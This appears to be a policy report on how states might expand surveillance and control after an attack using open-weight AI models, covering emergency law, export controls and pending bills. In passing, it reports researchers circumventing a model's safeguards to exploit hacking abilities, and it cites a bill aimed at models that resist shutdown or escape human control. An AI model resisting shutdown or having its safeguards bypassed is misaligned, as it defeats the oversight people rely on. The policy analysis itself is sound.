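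France's Constitutional Council struck down parts of the emergency regime, and Hollande abandoned a plan to write the state of emergency into the constitution after the two houses of parliament could not agree on a related measure to strip convicted terrorists of their nationality. France still comes closest of the three countries to the ratchet effect that Higgs described, because the executive kept a reduced version of its emergency powers.

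### Norway after July 22

Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian right-wing extremist, killed 77 people on July 22, 2011, by setting off a bomb outside government offices in Oslo and then shooting people at a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. Prime Minister Jens Stoltenberg, who led the Labour Party, called for "more democracy, more openness". An ordinary court tried Breivik in public in 2012 and sentenced him to 21 years of preventive detention, which courts can extend as long as they consider him dangerous.

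Norwegians' trust in other people and in public institutions rose after the attacks, according to "After Utøya" (2012) by Dag Wollebæk and colleagues. In August 2012, an independent commission reported that officials could have prevented the bombing by carrying out security measures they had already adopted, and that police could have reached Breivik sooner. It blamed poor leadership and coordination much more than a lack of legal powers.

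Even Norway changed some laws, but it did so gradually and through ordinary legislation. In 2013 parliament made it a crime for one person to prepare a terrorist attack alone, and in 2016 it let police secretly read data on suspects' devices with a court's permission. It later voted to ban many semi-automatic rifles. In 2020 it authorized bulk collection of communications that cross the country's borders, though by then the government was more concerned with foreign threats than with another Breivik.

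Breivik acted alone and police arrested him within hours, so officials had little reason to claim that a wider campaign was under way. It is hard to know how restrained Norway would have remained after a second attack.

### The fight over encryption

Encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, is the closest precedent for open AI models. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP. Copies soon spread abroad, even though US export rules then treated strong encryption as a weapon. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996.

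In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted an encryption chip called Clipper, for which the government would hold the keys. Technology companies and civil liberties groups opposed it, few customers wanted it, and the plan failed. In 2000 the government relaxed most of its export controls on encryption.

The attacks of September 11 reopened the argument over government access to encrypted data. Two days later, Senator Judd Gregg called for requiring encryption products to give the government access. A poll that week found that 72 percent of Americans thought laws against encryption would help prevent similar attacks. But by mid-October Gregg's office said he had no plans to introduce a bill, and the PATRIOT Act contained no such requirement. Banks and online shops depended on encryption, foreign developers would have kept supplying it, and investigators had found no sign that the hijackers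 had used it.

The government kept trying to gain access to encrypted messages. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed in 2013 that the NSA had spent about $250 million a year on a programme that included secretly influencing commercial products to make them easier to break into. After a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI got a court order requiring Apple to help unlock one attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case when someone else found a way into the phone.

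The episode is evidence against the prediction that a frightened government will always ban dangerous software. It also suggests that defeating a ban might not free people from surveillance, since the NSA responded covertly. The comparison with AI is imperfect because encryption protected ordinary people's money, so a weakness in it would have hurt them directly. Many businesses use open models too, but they could often switch to closed ones. A new frontier model also requires far more computing power than a new encryption program, so a government has a better chance of stopping it.

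### What keeps a response limited?

These cases suggest that several conditions matter, but there are too few cases to separate the effect of each. Norway, for example, combined high trust and strong institutions with the absence of a second attack.

Strong institutions helped most when someone outside the executive had to decide whether the danger continued. Japan's commission had the power to refuse the government and used it. France also has independent courts and free elections, but its parliament kept renewing the state of emergency. Constitutional guarantees may protect less than they appear to. *Is constitutionalized media freedom only window dressing?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) found that provisions protecting the press or judicial independence did not reduce the loss of press freedom after terrorist attacks.

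High public trust in government can lead to either centralization or restraint. In Davis and Silver's survey, Americans who trusted the government were more willing to give up liberties, yet Norway had high trust and showed restraint. Perhaps trust mainly gives leaders more freedom to choose. Stoltenberg could reassure people without promising a crackdown, while Bush could ask for new powers and get them. If so, high trust protects against centralization only when leaders don't want more power.

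Organized opposition made a clearer difference in the encryption case than in France. The companies and campaigners who resisted Gregg's proposal had fought similar ones for most of the 1990s, so they already had allies and arguments. French civil liberties groups won some court cases, but few legislators were willing to oppose the state of emergency soon after the killings. The open-model coalition that formed during the dispute over Kimi K3 may also have allies and arguments ready after an attack.

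Repeated attacks make temporary powers harder to end, as happened in France after the Nice attack. The public does not seem to grow numb to attacks, at least over the range that Western countries have experienced. The attacks near London Bridge in 2017 and 2019 increased support for restrictive security policies by similar amounts, and two decades of research show no clear decline in people's reactions to Islamist terrorism. The response to a single AI-enabled attack might therefore resemble Norway's, but a second attack a few months later could make it much more like France's.

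Whether the government can control the technology also matters, but mostly for the form of its response. Japan could ban sarin because few people had a legitimate use for it and because making it required chemicals and equipment that police could look for. The United States could not remove PGP from the world's computers, so the NSA turned to the companies and products that people used to communicate.

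## Why might a crisis from open models lead to wider controls than one from closed models?

If an attacker uses a closed model, a government can order one company to stop serving it. That would not work for an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A government that still wants to restrict the model has to act on the websites that offer it, the computers that run it or the people who use it, and may end up monitoring many people who have done nothing wrong. The backlash argument depends heavily on this difference. But a government might instead protect the attackers' targets, or decide that trying to control the copies is hopeless.

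### What can a government still control?

If the attackers in the hospital example, in which sixty patients die, had used a closed model, its developer could have banned their accounts, looked for other customers making similar requests, and tightened the filters for everyone that night. The developer of an open model can't do any of this, so the government would have to find another way to prevent more attacks.

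The table compares the main control points, meaning the places where a state can apply a restriction. The first row applies only to closed models and is included for comparison.

| Control point | What it can stop | How many people it affects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Further use of that model | One company, and possibly all its customers | Stolen copies and rival models |
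| Future open releases | The spread of more capable models | A few developers, and everyone who would have used the models | Copies already in circulation, and foreign developers |
| Websites that host models | Casual downloads | A few companies and their many users | Copies on other sites and private disks |
| Cloud companies | Use of large models on rented machines | All their customers, if the companies must check each one | Attackers with their own hardware, and foreign clouds |
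| Chip suppliers | New data centres for buyers the state distrusts | Mostly large buyers | Chips already sold, and models that run on ordinary computers |
| Users' devices | Use of a banned model at home | Potentially everyone with a computer or phone | Altered copies, and machines that stay offline |
| Materials for an attack | Attacks that need something scarce | Laboratories, suppliers and their customers | Attacks that need only software or common goods |
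| Targets | Attacks that better defences can withstand | Owners of the systems that need protecting | Whatever nobody has protected yet |

A rule on future releases is probably the easiest to enforce, but it doesn't affect the model the hospital attackers used. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The right chokepoint depends a good deal on the model's size.

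RUSI estimated that the hardware to run a leading open model released in July would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. At that rate, an attacker could rent the hardware for a week for about £7,500, if a company would rent it out for so short a time. So most people who want to misuse the largest open models will probably have to deal with a cloud company or an inference provider (a company that runs open models for paying customers).

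Inference providers do not seem to supervise their customers very closely. RUSI reviewed what five prominent providers had published about their services and found that none described a compulsory safety filter on every request and answer. A user whose request is blocked by one provider can try another. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal from the US military academy at West Point, proposes extending safety obligations to these companies. This would make a hosted open model rather like a closed one, but would not affect anyone who runs a model at home.

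This approach works only while dangerous models are too big for ordinary computers. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, explains that AI policies have relied on computing power because large data centres are expensive and hard to hide. He expects smaller and more efficient models to weaken those policies. He cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months (the range is five to thirteen), and that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in 2031.

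Smaller models also need less computing power, so people who now rent machines could use their own. A government that wanted to keep track of them would have to extend its controls from a few cloud companies to everyone's laptops. Kembery warned that progress might stall, and two years later the leading open models still need data-centre hardware. But an attacker may not need a leading model if a small one eventually becomes dangerous enough.

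Controls on closed models can also affect many people. In June, when the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, the company cut off everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, according to the University of Surrey. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that a small group increasingly decides who may use frontier models, on national security grounds and on terms that outsiders can't see.

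A crisis over a closed model could therefore centralize control as much as one over an open model, or more. However, nobody logged the downloads or searched the computers of the people who lost access in June, and they could use the models again once the controls ended. An open model gives a government a reason to watch ordinary users. It has little need to do so with a closed model, because it can give orders to the company that provides the model.

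### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument that a sufficiently dangerous technology could make this kind of surveillance necessary. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it has no way to put a ball back.

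Bostrom's main example is a world with "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

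In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, the government might close every physics department, but students would guess the reason and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After a few cities had been destroyed, the government might confiscate glass and batteries. It would then need informants, police raids on homes and constant digital monitoring to find what people had hidden.

The hypothesis itself is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three things define that condition:

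- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People have very different motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

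Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction even under threat of punishment. In a country of 70 million, one in a million would be 70 people. If each of them could destroy a city and the police stopped 95 percent, the country would still lose three or four cities. Since nobody could identify the 70 in advance, the police would have to watch all 70 million.

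Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because some technologies would need just one willing user.

Bostrom considers what extremely effective preventive policing might look like. In his "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send a drone or the police. Such policing could not protect a country from attackers in a state that refused to stop them, or from a government that had strong reasons to use the dangerous technology itself. For those cases, Bostrom thinks the world would need effective global governance.

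Bostrom's argument is conditional, and he does not recommend building the panopticon. He is unsure whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He acknowledges that stronger policing and global governance have very serious potential downsides, and warns that his brief treatment of the objections does not mean they are weak. He adds that a system capable of totalitarian control is a risk even if its builders never intend to use it that way.

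On the evidence so far, today's open models are nowhere near a black ball. Bostrom's threshold of fifteen percent of the world's population is about 1.2 billion people, whereas the imagined hospital attack kills sixty. His argument would not justify universal surveillance after an attack of that size. Politicians could still use its reasoning for much smaller harms, since it resembles the argument that government lawyers made for collecting everyone's telephone records.

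### Nielsen's friendlier alternative

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but also offers an alternative, the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable, even if it never leaves the semi-anarchic condition. Nielsen sees a range of positions between the two. Someone near the friendly end can think it is enough to ban particular harmful products, as governments did with leaded petrol, and see no need to monitor everyone.

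Nielsen thinks which world we live in depends on more than physics. Whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can fight it. This suggests that people can make the world less vulnerable. Vaccines limit what a given pathogen can do, and fixing software flaws limits what a given hacking tool can do. Neither requires the state to find out who has the pathogen or the tool.

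Bostrom also wanted to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, but he wrote largely for altruistic researchers, funders and officials. Nielsen doubts that altruism is enough, because safety benefits everyone and markets therefore supply too little of it. He suggests an "AI danger tax" on AI companies for the harm their products cause, possibly including harm from open models they release. The tax would fall on developers, who are far fewer than users. But it would be hard to set the rate for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, and an American tax would not reach many of the Chinese companies that make the leading open models.

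He also sketches what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance" as a possible way to keep a liberal society safe. The phrase implies that some surveillance may be necessary, but that its operators must prove it is beneficial. After an attack, a government would be tempted to start the surveillance before meeting that requirement.

### Surveillance that starts out justified

A government doesn't need bad intentions for surveillance to spread. Samuel Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a scenario in which society really does need more surveillance to stop people from misusing dangerous AI. The surveillance then undergoes "mission creep", as officials use it for other purposes. In a related scenario, a temporary surveillance state never ends. (The Center is a research group that studies how to prevent suffering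 on a very large scale.)

Martin concludes that no single strategy can address all the risks of misuse, because some remedies conflict. Closer surveillance, for example, makes a terrorist attack less likely but abuse by the state more likely, and the risk of abuse remains even if the terrorist threat is real.

The report's examples of totalitarianism are extreme, with an ideology imposing itself on most of humanity. Based on rough intuition, Martin rates this kind of outcome as fairly severe but not very plausible, and thinks a marginal increase in authoritarianism is more likely. The milder outcome has a clear precedent in the Patriot Act's delayed-notice searches, which ended up being used mainly in drug cases.

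### What would it take to investigate a model on someone's laptop?

RUSI's September analysis argues that Britain should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open models before serious criminals use them routinely. The main law is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which Parliament passed six years before ChatGPT appeared.

Suppose British police suspect a man of using an open model to write ransomware. If he uses an inference provider, it may have his payment details and perhaps his requests. RUSI notes that these providers often rent their processors from another company, so investigators would first have to establish which company holds which data. Either company could be abroad. It may also be unclear whether the Act's duties on telecommunications operators cover a business that answers questions with an AI model.

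If a suspect runs an open model on his own machine, there may be no company that police can ask for records of his use. They could seize the machine, but that would alert him, and they may want to find his accomplices first. They could instead hack it. The UK's Investigatory Powers Act calls this equipment interference, and a police force generally needs a judicial commissioner to approve the warrant.

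Computer Weekly's *Why the UK needs to rethink the Investigatory Powers Act* welcomes the Act's formal process for authorizing official hacking, but criticizes the continued lack of protocols for doing it safely and reliably, like those for copying the contents of a seized phone or computer. This gap has already caused trouble in court. After French police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, many British hearings on the resulting evidence became preoccupied with how to interpret the Act. A defendant whose laptop police had hacked could likewise question whether the incriminating files were there before the hack.

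Seizure and hacking both require a suspect. If nobody suspects a man and he never contacts a provider, the state would need reports from everyone's devices to find him through his use of the model.

Britain has already made a demand on that scale, though for a different purpose. Big Brother Watch's *Court rules UK government can no longer hide Apple encryption order* reports that in November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal forced the government to confirm that it had ordered Apple to break its encryption services for British users. The anti-surveillance group says the order would expose tens of millions of people who store data with Apple.

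That order does not require Apple to look for AI models, but it shows that a government can try to reach a whole population's devices through one company, and can keep the attempt secret. So people who run open models at home might still be monitored, even though no provider logs their use.

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* argues that the Act has not kept up with the intelligence agencies' use of AI, and that the gaps can undermine people's rights. If Parliament rewrote the Act in the weeks after an attack, it would probably agree more easily on giving the police the powers they lack than on adding these missing protections for the public.

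### When could a government leave the copies alone?

The case for wider control is weakest where someone can defend the target or restrict the materials. These measures also work whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or none, so a government can adopt them before investigators know which.

Controls against attacks on computer networks would most obviously start with the target, since an attacker needs little beyond a computer and a connection. In 2026 the US National Security Agency and its British and European counterparts warned of major vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. Several governments' websites then went offline, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. This disrupted the websites' owners and visitors, but it did not require anyone to find out who had which AI model.

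Officials may already think it is futile to limit the tools attackers use. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organizations about AI-enabled attacks. Risky Business' *Open weight models make the Mythos debate moot* (2026) says they did so because they recognized that no one can restrict AI's offensive abilities to people with good intentions any longer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) reaches a similar view about sophisticated attackers, and concludes that institutions have to adapt to powerful AI tools being widely available.

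This is good evidence that the spread of a dangerous capability does not automatically lead to wider control. But it comes from officials preparing for attacks, before they had to explain sixty deaths. After an attack, some of them might conclude that the state has to control users because it cannot control the copies, especially if defence looked too slow. The Manhattan Institute notes that the firms most at risk of cyberattacks also tend to underinvest in protecting themselves. AI can help these firms prepare repairs as well as help attackers find flaws, but a hospital with old equipment still needs someone to install the repairs.

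A biological attack also requires materials and equipment, which are a better point of control. Nuclear weapons show how much control over materials can matter. Nielsen recounts that the weapons designer Ted Taylor believed a crude bomb could be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who had the plutonium. The world's safety depends largely on how few people can get plutonium.

For biology, Bostrom suggests background checks in some laboratories. He also suggests that governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. This resembles the choice between closed and open AI models, since a company can refuse an order but can't supervise a machine in someone's garage. Restricting synthesis machines would affect many scientists, but far fewer people than restricting AI models would.

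It would not stop a trained biologist with legitimate access, or someone who collected a pathogen from nature. If it failed, people would be much harder to protect than a computer network, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, while engineers can sometimes repair a software flaw within days. A government facing a second release during those months would have the strongest reason to search for everyone who might be preparing one, including by examining the AI models on their computers.

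## What powers could governments use, and would they nationalize AI?

An American president can already have a closed AI model shut down within hours, as the Trump administration showed in June 2026, but no existing power would let a president recall an open one. Governments seem unlikely to take full ownership of AI developers even after a major attack, mainly because they can direct private companies without buying them.

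### What can an American president do now?

Officials would probably begin with laws that Congress wrote without AI in mind. The table shows the most important ones.

| Law | What triggers it | What it reaches | Who can check it | When the power ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president declares an emergency | Nothing by itself, but it unlocks powers in other laws | Congress, subject to a veto | After a year, unless the president renews it |
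| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Property and transactions that involve foreigners | Courts and Congress | When the emergency ends |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president decides that national defence calls for it | Companies that supply goods, services or information | Courts and Congress | When Congress stops renewing the Act |
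| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | The Commerce Department finds a risk to national security | Technology that leaves the country or reaches foreigners | Mostly Congress, since the law limits court review | No fixed date |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act (1934) | The president proclaims a war, a threat of war or, for radio, another emergency | Communications networks | Courts and Congress | For wired networks, within six months of the end of the war or threat |

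On the night of the imagined hospital attack, the president could declare a national emergency, which would unlock special powers in more than 120 laws. The emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, but this is a weak limit because the president alone decides whether to renew. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's consent, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision made such votes subject to a veto, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both houses.

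The president would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act next. If the attackers had used Kimi K3, the president could freeze Moonshot's American assets and forbid American companies to pay it. The Act would be of little use if the model, its developer and the attackers were all American.

The Act has a large gap even when the model is foreign. Congress barred presidents from using it to restrict the import or export of "informational materials" in any format, an exemption that helped TikTok in 2020. A website hosting K3 would argue that a file of weights is information. The government could reply that the file works more like a machine, or point to an exception for exports that the United States controls to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons. No court appears to have settled the question.

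In February 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act further, ruling 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to impose tariffs. The decision suggests that the justices will resist a president who claims a sweeping new power based on general wording. But it did not affect the powers to freeze property and forbid transactions, which a president would use against a model's developer.

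The Defense Production Act is more useful for getting things made than for stopping people from using them. The government could make a developer of closed models serve hospitals ahead of other customers, or make a cloud company reserve computing power for people repairing damage from an attack. The government can also use the Act to demand information. President Biden's 2023 order used it to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. After an attack, officials might try to use the same power to find out who had been running a particular model on rented machines, but they would learn nothing about people who ran it at home.

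Export rules are poorly suited to published weights because they exclude technology and software that are already public. The Biden administration put the weights of some closed models under export control in January 2025 but left out public weights. Export controls on open models would also do little about misuse inside the United States, as an article in Just Security points out.

Section 706 is the most drastic of these powers. In a war, or under the threat of one, the president could close or take control of wired communications networks. No president has used it to shut down any part of the internet. A shutdown might stop new downloads of a model for a while, but it would also cut off the hospitals, and the attackers' copies would still work offline.

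### Would the First Amendment protect the weights?

A president who found a usable power could still lose in court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It agreed that code is speech but thought the law could restrict what the code did when someone ran it.

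Weights are a harder case. Researchers study them, but nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code, and most people download them to make a computer do something. A court would probably give them some protection, then ask whether the government had a serious reason for the restriction and had kept it narrow. An order against hosting the one model used in the attack would have a fair chance of surviving that test, but a ban on publishing any capable model would be much harder to defend. Still, judges tend to defer to the government on national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned.

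The courts came closest to this problem in 1979, when The Progressive, a magazine, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, based on unclassified sources. In March a federal judge blocked publication, one of very few times an American court has done so on national security grounds. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. The court order had delayed the article for six months, but it could not keep the information secret once another publication had printed it.

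### How did the government shut down Fable 5?

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary vetting system, according to *AI Legislative Status*, a summary by the law firm Buchanan. The order asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) explains that agencies were to design a classified process for deciding which models the order covered. The order has no expiry date, but any president can revoke it.

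Ten days later, on a Friday afternoon, the government moved from requests to an order. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company could give any foreigner access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone late that evening.

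The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 export law that covers emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that foreign military intelligence services might obtain, which names countries such as China and Russia. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger.

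Press reports gave a more likely explanation. An American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration that found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government never published evidence that would let outsiders judge who was right.

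The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Four days later the department withdrew the controls completely, 18 days after imposing them, but said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

Lawyers had several objections. Mayer Brown found no earlier case in which the department had controlled access to an AI model as an export. Customers who use a model on an American server receive only its answers, and in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. A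 rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence was also an odd basis for denying access to Canadian office workers. Mayer Brown did accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual reason to worry about foreign spies.

The form of the order also drew criticism. The department often uses letters of this kind to stop chip exports to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the government doesn't make these letters public, and calls the reach of this one unprecedented. It also reports speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, since the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to write a law setting out a fair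 and public process.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The withdrawal may leave the court with nothing to decide, in which case the department will keep a power that it has used successfully and no judge has ruled on.

When officials acted in June, nobody had died and Trump had not declared an emergency. If they could do this over a disputed weakness in a closed model, they would hardly need new legislation to act against a closed model after sixty deaths. A similar letter to the developer of an open model would work only if it arrived before the developer released the weights.

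### How does the November computing rule differ?

The Commerce Department acted more slowly and openly on Chinese developers' use of American chips abroad. On November 16, it announced a rule to stop them from training their best models on these chips over the internet, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The rule, which took effect three days later, covers overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

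VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that the department published guidance on December 1. Some operators already serving these customers have until February 17, 2027 to get permission to continue, and officials will consider each request separately. Anyone can read the rule and see roughly whom it affects. Anthropic had only one evening, and the public learned what was in the letter only because someone obtained it.

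The rule may delay the next Chinese models. VOA cites a Reuters report that GLM-5.5, which Z.ai had planned for November, could slip into 2027 partly because of the restrictions. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Chinese developers may eventually get around the restrictions by training on Chinese chips, which some already use.

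This controls future open models without requiring anyone to monitor their users. However, it has no expiry date, and the department alone decides who gets permission.

### What would the two bills in Congress add?

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a very large AI model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. It defines imminent as "present or impending". The secretary would therefore have to show that a real risk existed, but not that a disaster was likely or close.

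The bill has much better time limits than most emergency laws. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires written reasons and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary must justify the order. Congress must receive a copy of each order within three days. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, a company could face penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

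But under this bill, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. An order as long as the June shutdown could therefore end before a judge could consider whether the evidence supported it.

The bill would also make its procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have ruled out the June letter if officials had based it on such a risk. But they cited the danger of foreign military intelligence getting access, and a future secretary could try the same justification.

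An order would cover altered versions of a model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, related companies, their successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A student who had already downloaded an open model's weights could keep using them. A website that kept offering the model after learning of the order might be breaking the law if a court decided it was acting together with the developer. An order against Moonshot would also be hard to enforce in Beijing.

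The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, mainly addresses systems that escape human control. Large developers would have to be able to slow down or shut off their models. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after certain incidents, such as a model resisting a shutdown or causing at least ten deaths in a way its developer or operator did not intend. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the company would carry out the order and the government would have no switch of its own.

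The bill doesn't mention open-weight models by name. It applies only to companies that offer a model over the internet and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It wouldn't cover a developer that only publishes weights, but it could cover a cloud company that runs open models for customers if that business grew large enough. The department would have to revise the definitions every year and consider how developers make weights available, so it might later try to extend the law. In August, Lieu justified the bill by pointing to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

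Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for its emergency orders. A company could appeal to the secretary within 48 hours, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, the appeal would fail. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that officials could use such a power quickly enough to stop an attack, and thinks they would be more likely to misuse it.

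Neither bill seems close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act waiting in House committees after its introduction on July 23. Both bills were still pending in mid-September, when WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the House was about to leave until after the midterm elections. They will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass them first. Sponsors can reintroduce them, so finished drafts with supporters in both parties would be ready after an attack.

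### What could Europe and China do?

The European Union can restrict a dangerous model without an emergency. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, poses a systemic risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on such models. It can demand information, test a model, and ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A company that ignores the Commission can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

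The Act exempts open models from some of the paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. It also provides for a "recall", which for a published model could mean that the developer takes down its own copy and stops distributing new ones. The Commission's powers are permanent, but they apply to companies rather than users, and disputes about the facts can go to an existing regulator and court.

China has planned for an AI emergency more explicitly. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 names AI security incidents as well as earthquakes and epidemics. Two months later Xi Jinping told senior officials that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the central government can also approve temporary restrictions on communications in a particular area after a serious incident.

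China already requires companies to register many AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. After an attack, the government could order developers to stop publishing weights and websites to remove them, without having to persuade an independent court. A crisis would change less in China than in the United States because China's executive already has more of the power. Like the United States, China would struggle to remove copies on private machines.

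### From voluntary promises to state ownership

Nationalization can mean several things, and the mildest is hardly nationalization at all. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and the companies still decide what to build and release.

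A company's promise is less voluntary when the government has just shown what it can do to a company that displeases it. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would give its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first. The government had requested this, but no order required it. OpenAI called it a short-term step, but for the time being officials were influencing who could use a private company's product.

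The Pentagon put much more direct pressure on Anthropic earlier in the year. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it permit all lawful uses, and threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act or declare it a supply-chain risk. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was essential and the second that it was dangerous.

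Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. The dispute did not involve open models or an attack, but it is some of the best evidence of what the government may want from AI developers. The government's demands included removing a limit on surveillance.

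The US government can also become a part owner. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. A shareholder of that size has influence but doesn't run the company. The magazine Reason lists such stakes among the ways the government has increasingly tried to control the AI sector.

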